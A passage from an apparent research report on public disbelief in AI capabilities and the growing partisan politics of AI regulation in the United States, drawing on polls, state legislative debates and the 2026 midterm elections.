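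Of the research on identity and AI, this study comes closest to explaining disbelief itself. But Wang presented it as a conference poster, and the abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the effect could be real and still matter very little. The study also implies that denial should grow as AI improves, but Gallup found that the share of Americans who rated AI worse than people fell on several tasks between 2023 and 2026. Denial could still have hardened among people whose work AI threatens most, since a national average would hide a change in a small group.

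Studies of workers suggest that people can usually feel threatened by AI without denying what it can do. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* covers psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service. Perceived usefulness and similar factors accounted for 78.3% of the differences in whether they intended to use generative AI, and adding a sense of threat to their professional identity raised this to 78.7%. The staff could see AI as useful and threatening at once. However, if threat leads people to rate AI as less useful, the calculation counts that effect under usefulness, so the 0.4-point increase may understate the influence of threat.

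*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) also found that people who believed humans are unique were less willing to work alongside AI, but emotional reactions to dealing with AI mattered more. Both studies of workers measured willingness to use AI, which doesn't show whether they doubt its abilities, since a therapist may refuse a tool even while believing it works.

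### Disliking the remedy

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) proposed a cause of disbelief that does not depend on group loyalty. Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

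In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about global warming from the United Nations' climate panel and a proposed remedy. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted the scientists' estimate of future warming when the remedy was taxation or government regulation, and 55% did when it was new technology promoted through the free market. In another study, people who supported gun control were sceptical about evidence on crime when it conflicted with the remedies they favoured, so the effect is not limited to conservatives. Campbell told VICE News that the cause is a person's own ideology and has nothing to do with belonging to a group.

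Campbell thinks that a remedy should logically have no influence on whether people believe in a problem. That is a little too strict, because a reader who sees a warning next to a call for new taxes may infer that a campaigner chose the evidence, and discount it. Still, the climate panel's statement was the same in both versions, and a 33-point gap seems too large to come only from suspicion of whoever wrote the rest of the page.

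The theory predicts that conservatives who dislike regulation will doubt a warning about AI more when the proposed remedy is federal licensing than when it is lawsuits or better security technology. It predicts that people on the left will doubt the warning when the remedy leaves companies in charge. For example, some people in the industry argue that a careful company should build the most powerful systems before a reckless one does. A socialist who finds that prospect intolerable has a motive to think that nobody can build such systems.

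No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people the same warning about AI with different remedies attached. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, conservatives were less supportive of both using AI and regulating it, so their dislike of regulation had not made them comfortable with AI. But Campbell and Kay's theory concerns warnings that come with a remedy, and the survey did not present any. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) lists preferred policy tools among four things that could make AI a partisan issue, based partly on a survey of 129 state legislators.

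The prediction for the right is also less simple than it was for climate change, because the American right is divided over the remedy. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a September event where one speaker called AI systems out-of-control "algorithmic immigrants". Conservatives who think like that should find regulation attractive, so solution aversion would not make them doubt the danger.

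Dislike of a remedy may also affect how much people care about a problem they accept is real. In four experiments, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025, *Solution spillover*) found that pairing an issue with a liberal or conservative remedy made liberals and conservatives disagree more about how important the issue was. For AI, this effect may matter more than outright disbelief, since most people want rules but few base their vote on them.

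### The autocomplete view

In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, that left-wing intellectuals had convinced themselves AI was something to hate, mock and ignore. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which had all published versions of the argument that language models cannot think or understand because they only predict the next word. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls language models "spicy autocomplete".

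Kagan-Kans traces the argument to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 she and three colleagues published a paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which repeat probable sequences of words without knowing what they mean. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. No improvement in performance could refute that claim. Kagan-Kans thinks people who borrow her argument mistake this philosophical position for a measurement of what AI can do.

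He compares the result to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to warm the planet until one learns how it absorbs infrared radiation. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" is roughly accurate about how a model produces text, but the description does not show how good the text can be. Predicting the next line of a proof well may require something that works like mathematical skill. The description is also incomplete, because companies now train models further to give responses people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

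The comparison with climate denial is logically fair, but it explains people's motives less well. People who deny climate change usually oppose the remedies, whereas many left-wing critics of AI want the government to restrain the companies, so denying AI's capabilities doesn't help them avoid a policy they dislike. The evidence also changed much faster for AI. Kagan-Kans accepts that the view of chatbots as autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023, when they were more like toys.

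His best evidence for group pressure is how people who disagree are treated. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes moderately about AI, said he would post less on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there had become so fraught. A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him off the earth too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said people regularly call him a useful idiot for the technology companies. Kahan's theory requires this kind of social penalty, but a few incidents on one network cannot show how many people it affects.

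### What the critics reply

The technology journalist Brian Merchant responded with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points out that polls show more concern than enthusiasm, that local coalitions have often blocked data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit AI. He argues that much of this came from left-wing criticism of AI's effects on jobs, energy use and artists' rights. He also suspects that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate.

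Merchant is a critic of the industry but not a disbeliever. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, he said he would not call AI useless and that there was little dispute that it can write code. His concern is power, which a technology can shift without working very well. The organiser Kelly Hayes opened her podcast interview with him by asking what happens when a technology does this (*The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*).

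In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer take this argument further and criticise their own side for relying on the word "hype". Calling AI hype is a technical claim that it cannot do what its sellers promise, but employers can still hold down wages by threatening to replace workers with a mediocre system. The paper compares AI to cheap furniture, which captured much of the market without matching the quality of what it replaced.

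Catherine Bracy, who leads the advocacy group TechEquity, mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that anyone who works on AI policy on the left has to admit that dismissal is widespread there. This is stronger evidence than quotations from magazines because she helps to lead a Californian coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups. She thinks it makes little political difference whether AI will soon match human intelligence, because it is already changing society. She also thinks the left gained ground largely because the industry behaved so badly.

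The magazines are a poor guide to the left as a whole. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, ran a cover story that took the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, though its writer complained in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* that the left was not engaging with the subject. Kagan-Kans thinks left-of-centre politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, are handling AI better than the intellectuals. According to a reply in Aftermath, people of all political leanings dislike AI. Voters don't show the divide that Kagan-Kans describes among magazines, since Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to tell Pew that AI was overhyped.

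### Reasons to distrust the companies

Critics also have good reasons to discount what company leaders say. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that executives who say their technology might destroy the world, but build it anyway, must seem to a newcomer to be either psychopaths or insincere.

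Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists cases where companies passed off human work as automation. Workers in India handled payments for Amazon's "just walk out" shops, and engineers in India did the work of a supposed AI software engineer. These companies misled people about what their products could do, which is a better reason to doubt claims about AI's abilities than a general dislike of billionaires. Bender also recalls that researchers had oversold AI before, and that critical reports in 1966 and 1973 led the American and British governments to cut funding.

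Distrust of this kind can produce disbelief without any bias, as it did for Ben and his government toxicologists. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment showing that the source can matter. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic views that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned people that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. The experiment tested views on economics, not on AI's abilities, and the warning gave people a rational reason for doubt as well as a partisan one.

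Distrust cannot explain most public disbelief, however. Far more people distrust AI companies' motives than call AI overhyped, so most of those people still think the technology matters. The low scorers on the Future of Life Institute's quiz trusted AI executives as much as university researchers.

### Understanding and performance

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate the claim that AI does not understand from the claim that it does not work, because people often accept one and reject the other. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI into chains of reasoning, four speakers accepted that AI can imitate conversation and emotion but argued that deep relationships need something more, such as consciousness or shared mortality.

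Bender disputes claims about what AI systems can do, as well as claims that they understand. She argues that companies infer general abilities from a limited set of tests, and that these claims are unsupported without a theory of how a system gets its answers. She adds that fluent text leads readers to imagine a mind behind it, as users of the chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. Both warnings are sound when the evidence is an impressive conversation, but they do not apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a program can check each step of a proof regardless of how fluent the text is.

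| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models do not understand meaning | First, an agreed definition of understanding | Open, and test results alone cannot close it |
| Chatbots rearrange old text without going beyond it (The New York Review of Books) | A correct result that nobody had written before | Wrong about results, since AI has proved new theorems |
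| AI does not do useful work | Success on real jobs | Wrong as a general claim, though the best model still fell short on most freelance projects |
| Progress will stall after GPT-5 (n+1, autumn 2025) | Results from later models | Wrong so far: the best score on those projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
| AI will not replace your job (Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, 2025) | Employment over several years | Unsettled |

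Human proofs also build on known mathematics, so a defender of the autocomplete view could say that the Riemann proof only recombines known mathematics, but the view would then have no practical consequence. Oversight depends on what systems can do, so an inspector worried about attacks on a bank does not need to know whether the model understands banking.

### Identity, distrust or ordinary inference

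The evidence best fits the view that most public disbelief about AI comes from ordinary reasoning with poor information. Many people have seen only weak or old models, judge them as they would judge a person, and misunderstand how they work. Their doubts have also eased as AI has improved, which we would expect if they were responding to evidence, even slowly.

Party identity can account for only a little of this doubt. YouGov found in April that 32% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans rated AI worse than professional programmers. If Democrats, roughly a third of the sample, had answered as Republicans did, the overall share would have been about 20% instead of 24%. Some of that four-point difference may reflect how often each party's supporters use AI. Loyalty to a profession or a circle of friends could also explain some of the doubt, but nobody has measured its effect on beliefs about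 AI capability.

Distrust explains more of the disbelief among the left-wing writers and academics who follow AI closely. Their choice of experts probably reinforces that disbelief. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that researchers who expected rapid progress were more likely to leave universities for industry, where they could get the computing power they needed. It is sensible to trust professors and distrust companies, but somebody who does so will therefore hear mostly from sceptics and can reach the wrong conclusion.

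That explanation is weaker when the evidence does not come from a company, as with the independent check of the Riemann proof. People who follow the subject and still say AI cannot produce new mathematics need some other reason. Plausible ones are loyalty to a group that treats the opposite view as a betrayal and a wounded sense of professional worth. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's article wrote that colleagues mainly feared what chatbots were doing to education, and that the claim that ChatGPT gets everything wrong was "just cope".

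## How AI is becoming a party issue

In the late 1990s, supporters of the two main American parties gave similar answers about global warming, but ten years later their answers differed sharply. Party loyalty explains little of the public's doubt about AI so far, but it could explain much more in the future. If that happened, any AI law one party passed would be an obvious target for the other.

### Party cues and issue ownership

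Few voters have studied whether the government should test AI models before release. They can instead rely on a party cue, a signal from a party or its leaders about what position to take. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a welfare policy that was either generous or strict. When the students didn't know the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the policy, they mostly sided with their own party, whatever the policy contained. They also denied that the party's position had influenced them.

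*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that on polarised issues people follow their own party's politicians and pay less attention to arguments. It may therefore be easiest to persuade people on the merits of an issue in its early years, before the parties disagree.

Nobody appears to have repeated Cohen's experiment with AI by showing people the same proposal for testing models under different party labels. The closest substitute is to check whether Republicans have adopted the position of President Trump, who wants to develop AI as fast as possible. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation ahead of safety and 28% thought the reverse. Yet 73% of Republicans said they put safety first themselves, close to the 80% of Democrats who did.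 Respondents gave up nothing by choosing safety, so the answers may exaggerate the agreement. Trump's position also seems to have been a weak cue, since 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his handling of AI, although all of them had an opinion of his overall performance.

Issue ownership is the public's view that one party handles an issue better than the other. A party that owns an issue gains when the issue dominates the news, so its politicians have a reason to keep talking about it. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans agreed with Republicans on crime and 29% with Democrats, while Democrats led by 14 points on both healthcare and the environment. On AI, 51% agreed with neither party.

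### Four triggers in state legislatures

Jacobson and colleagues studied AI policy when the parties had hardly taken positions on it. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered their survey, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were somewhat over-represented. The researchers also followed the debates over AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a party split, which the table lists with examples from the survey and the debates.

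| Trigger | What the parties agreed on | What divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition (what the law should fix) | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern: 76% of Democrats, 70% of Republicans | Racial bias |
| Policy tool (how the law should fix it) | Making companies assess the risks of certain AI products | Formal regulation: 67% of Democrats preferred it, 38% of Republicans |
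| Stakeholders (who argues for and against) | Listening to academics on specific questions | Listening to private companies, which Republicans ranked much higher |
| Policy field (the area of law the issue joins) | Self-driving cars: 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Police use of AI: 51% of Democrats thought so, 18% of Republicans |

Idaho's 2019 law could have set off all four. It concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill narrowly passed its first committee, but the Republican-dominated legislature then approved it unanimously.

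The bill's supporters first told the committee that the software was racially biased because it allowed discrimination indirectly. One representative denied that it took race or nationality into account. A spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers thought the danger speculative and said the existing cash bail system was already unfair. Representative Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then changed the argument, saying his main complaint was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. People who disagreed about bias could still agree that the public should be able to see how the software works.

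The original bill required evidence that the software was free of bias, but legislators doubted that anyone could supply it. The amended bill dropped that requirement and made the documents behind the software open to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

Unusually, an industry was lobbying for regulation, and Republican legislators tend to listen to business. The American Bail Coalition represents companies that insure bail bonds and lose business when software leads judges to release more people without bail. Its director, Jeff Clayton, helped draft the bill and testified for it.

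The last obstacle was the policy field, crime, which divides the parties. Chaney held up his phone in the hearing and talked about how much technological intrusion people had learned to accept. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over algorithms Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The discussion turned to the state's own use of AI, and some sceptical legislators became interested. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means placing a new issue in whichever policy field has the most favourable politics.

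To reach agreement, Idaho's legislators settled for a law that lets the public inspect the software but doesn't require anyone to show that it is fair. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that many such agreements are a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to avoid a stronger one. The Illinois laws fit that description, as the next table shows.

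| Law | Main problem debated | Tool | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Employers must notify applicants and get consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to that law | Racial bias | Some employers must report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers must test their systems and report | Party line |
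| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including bias and accuracy | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Both parties in favour |

Colorado's 2022 law was tougher than its 2021 law, yet more Republicans voted for it, so tough laws do not always split the parties. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the bill, while insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it. No academics testified that year. In 2022, six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

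The two debates also differed in the problem they addressed, the policy field and whether the state or private companies used the AI, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they missed any bill that party conflict blocked. All four debates took place before ChatGPT was released.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed local elected officials in the months before and after that release, asking 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023 whether the government should regulate AI. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. In both years the parties disagreed more about policies than about what AI would do. This fits the state legislators' answers and suggests that politicians divide over AI policy sooner than over AI's dangers.

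A law requiring tests of frontier models would avoid some of the triggers of partisan division. The danger that an AI system will help someone build a weapon isn't associated with either party, and testing for it falls under national security, where Republicans are comfortable with a strong government. But mandatory testing is formal regulation, which Republican legislators liked much less than Democrats did, and the companies involved now lobby far more effectively than Clearview did in Colorado.

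### Climate change and two vaccines

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president partly on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. At about that time, according to Gallup, just under half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. When the House passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it.

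The four triggers fit this history quite well. The remedy became a cap or a tax, which many Republicans opposed on principle. Oil and coal companies fought environmental groups, and the issue became part of environmental regulation, a field associated with Democrats. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have argued that Republican voters also reacted against messages from Democratic politicians, which appeared in the news more often than sceptical messages from Republicans. If that is right, a party can turn its opponents' voters against an issue just by promoting it prominently.

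AI differs from climate change in ways that could slow a partisan split. Cutting emissions threatens industries in particular states, many of them Republican, whereas the largest AI companies are mostly in Democratic California and have been on good terms with a Republican president. The parties also have no long-established positions on AI for voters to adopt.

Kahan's comparison of two vaccines suggests that the way an issue first reaches the public can decide its politics. The hepatitis B virus and the human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer. In 1991, federal advisers recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and most states later required it for school or child care, often through routine decisions by health officials. Parents heard about the vaccine from their paediatrician, and coverage passed 90%.

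The HPV vaccine arrived in 2006. Merck, its manufacturer, sought fast-track approval for girls and women only, then lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine for schoolgirls. In 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas, a Republican, ordered it for girls entering the sixth grade, and the legislature overturned his order within months. Many parents first heard about the vaccine from politicians who were arguing about their daughters' sex lives. Kahan argued in *Science* in 2013 that the vaccine would probably have been as uncontroversial as the hepatitis B vaccine if Merck had taken the ordinary route.

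The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because some of the conflict would probably have happened anyway. A vaccine for eleven-year-old girls raises questions about sex that a vaccine for babies does not, and American politics was more divided in 2007 than in 1991.

Frontier AI is currently taking both the quiet route and the political one. Government experts test models by agreement with the companies, and most voters have never heard of this testing, which resembles the quiet introduction of the hepatitis B vaccine. Data centres came to public attention through local protests and campaign advertisements.

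### The parties fear AI about equally

Democrats and Republicans see AI as almost equally risky. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, in which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The parties were also close on benefits, with 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans expecting AI to be very or extremely beneficial. Views of risk differed much more by age, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 rating AI very or extremely risky, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

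By this measure, AI in late 2025 was about as partisan as climate change was in the late 1990s. The survey question was broad, however, so a Republican may have been thinking of surveillance and a Democrat of job losses.

Beliefs about AI's effects on jobs and prices seem to follow party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada who would gain and who would lose from AI. The researchers used a statistical method to sort people into four groups by their pattern of answers. The groups ranged from people who expected AI to help workers and lower prices to people who expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers. The pessimists wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while the optimists preferred retraining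 and education.

Dolan reports that the groups lined up with existing party preferences but does not say how closely. Even a moderate link would matter, because the parties have long disagreed about jobs and corporate regulation. Politicians who describe AI as a threat to jobs will easily attract attention, but they will also tie AI to an existing party dispute.

Attitudes towards AI have also divided along party lines. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. In a May poll, also by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. That split is older than AI and would probably appear for most treaties. The parties are closer on domestic regulation. Voice of the People's *Common Ground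 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favour a federal agency to regulate AI.

### Neither party owned AI before the midterms

Polls in 2026 gave conflicting results on which party voters trusted on AI, and much of the difference came from the answer choices. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March, 20% said Republicans were better on AI, 19% said Democrats, 33% said neither was good and 24% saw little difference, The Washington Times (2026) reported. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, almost everyone picked one, and Democrats led 51% to 46%. A majority in a poll like Fox's can therefore consist largely of people who would have chosen neither party if offered that answer.

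In September, a New York Times/Siena poll found Republicans ahead of Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, points out that AI was the only issue where Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and on immigration, and by 10 on the deficit. On AI, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. In the same month, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats, so polls taken a few days apart gave different results.

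Voters probably did not see AI as either party's issue. Many probably named the party they liked in general. Democrats were more popular than Republicans that autumn, which makes their lack of a clear lead on AI more striking.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger over data centres. Technology had become one of the party's campaign themes. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements attacked technology companies or their political allies. It counts only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned the big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. The project campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it may have overcounted, but the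 increase is too large for overcounting to explain.

The most common advertisements linked data centres to the cost of living, or technology money to corruption in Washington. Some warned about the dangers of AI itself. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans.

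Voters were less divided than the campaigns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

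The number of votes the issue moved is less clear. More than half of voters told CBS News that data centres were a major factor. In a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be true because a voter can call several issues major factors. Data centres may have helped Democrats more as an example of the cost of living, which voters ranked first, than as a separate issue.

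*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group, released the poll. Republicans had a 2-point lead on AI in September, but the two polls covered different voters and used different questions, so they do not show that Democrats captured the issue within two months. Democrats also already led by 7 to 10 points on most issues in September. If that general lead carried over, it would account for a third to a half of the 21 points.

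The AI industry's political spending mostly worked against a party split. AI-related super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The Public First network, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

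Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is weak evidence of voters' views on regulation, because both candidates favoured it.

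In South Carolina, by contrast, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The industry's support became associated with Republicans in that race, even though the same network funds Democrats elsewhere. Most Republicans with money from either network lost, probably more because it was a bad year for Republicans than because of AI.

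Democrats came out of the midterms with a message they believe works. Whether it splits the public depends largely on how Republican politicians respond. Many of them have a reason to copy it, because their own voters dislike data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had grown more sceptical of data centres before he lost, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills. If other Republicans do the same, opposition to data centres could remain bipartisan. If they defend the industry because the president does, their voters will start to hear the opposite message from their own party, as they did on climate change.

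Neither outcome would settle the politics of frontier AI. A member of Congress who won by campaigning against high electricity bills has made no promise about testing models for dangerous abilities. Linking the two issues also carries some risk, because a testing law that Democrats present as part of a fight against technology companies could lose Republicans who would have supported it as a security measure.

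### Trust in regulators follows the president

Voters' confidence in regulators has already split by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how confident Americans were, in 2024 and in February 2026, that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop it responsibly. The table gives the share with little or no confidence, and counts independents with the party they lean towards.

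| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The national figure for the government rose by only 5 points because two large movements in opposite directions largely offset each other. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats in 2024 and 13 points less doubtful in 2026, a swing of 29 points in two years. On companies, the gap between the parties swung by 13 points, while the national figure did not change.

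Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and people asked about "the US government" probably think of whoever runs it. Americans have long tended to trust Washington more when their own party holds the White House, and trust in the government on AI seems to have quickly followed the same pattern. According to The Washington Times (2026), a Pew survey in 2025 had already found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI well.

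These shifts in confidence may reflect policy as well as party loyalty. Biden had ordered companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so Democrats who wanted strict rules had good reason to lose confidence. The Republican shift is harder to justify on policy grounds, because most Republicans also want more regulation and the administration had removed some. Republicans who wanted light rules could fairly have called the new policy effective, but loyalty to the president probably explains part of the change.

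Companies' reputations also seem to depend on their relations with the president. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks well-known American companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia and Meta also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic, new to the poll in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute may have kept Republicans from warming to Anthropic as they had to its rivals. This is a guess based on one company, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety could also have attracted Democrats.

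If confidence in the government's regulation of AI depends on which party holds the presidency, Democrats will still doubt that regulation in 2027, even though their party will control Congress. Their confidence should return, and Republicans' should fall, if a Democrat becomes president in 2029. If Democrats' confidence recovers in 2027, that would suggest that control of Congress also matters to some extent.

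If support for oversight depends on trusting the current government, it would shift from one party to the other when the presidency does. Pew's figures show that 46% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans did not lack confidence in the government in 2024. If only those people would back a new federal AI agency, and the parties are equal in size, 38% of partisans would have supported it that year, and about 61% of those supporters would have been Democrats. In 2026 the shares were 26% and 39%, so support would have fallen to about 33% of partisans, and only 40% of supporters would have been Democrats. The politicians who created the agency would have lost much of their own base's support for it, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

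Many people want AI rules while doubting the government that would write them, and Democrats in 2026 are the clearest example. Their distrust could still affect which powers they are willing to grant. A licence that officials can refuse requires much more trust in the president than a duty to publish test results, so a Democrat who watched the administration punish Anthropic might hesitate to support licensing. A Republican could have the same worry about a Democratic president's appointees after 2029.

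## What public support for oversight rests on

Confidence in the government's handling of AI may depend on which party holds the presidency, but in 2026 majorities of both parties wanted the government to regulate AI more. The pollsters who found this have different interests. Navigator Research is a progressive project that advises its allies on messaging. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,980 people that a climate journalism centre at the University of Southern California (USC) conducted in October for its podcast about data centres. News agencies sponsor two other polls, AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos. Labow reports the AP-NORC results, and the Reuters/Ipsos party figures appear in a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The oldest results in the table come from the Annenberg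 Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Supports stricter government regulation | – | 80% | 61% |
| USC, October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
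| Annenberg, February–March | Government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The AP-NORC question is the weakest evidence, because someone can think AI is developing too quickly and still not want a law. The other four questions are directly about rules, and Democrats lead Republicans on them by 13 to 24 points. Republican support was 15 points higher in USC's poll than in Annenberg's, but the two polls used different methods, so Republican support may not have risen. Navigator asked its question twice, and support grew from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October.

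Many people who like AI still want more regulation of it. Among people who told Navigator that they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation. In the Annenberg poll, 43% of those who expected AI's effects to be very positive still thought the government had done too little. Democrats and Republicans agree much less when pollsters mention politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That was the narrowest partisan gap among the eight policy areas in the survey.

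Support also depends on who would do the regulating. In a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts. These results are compatible, because a person can approve of an agency and still trust experts more, and the word "bipartisan" may have raised support in the first poll. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release and 48% thought the government should, so some people who want testing apparently do not want the government to do it.

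### A choice experiment in seven countries

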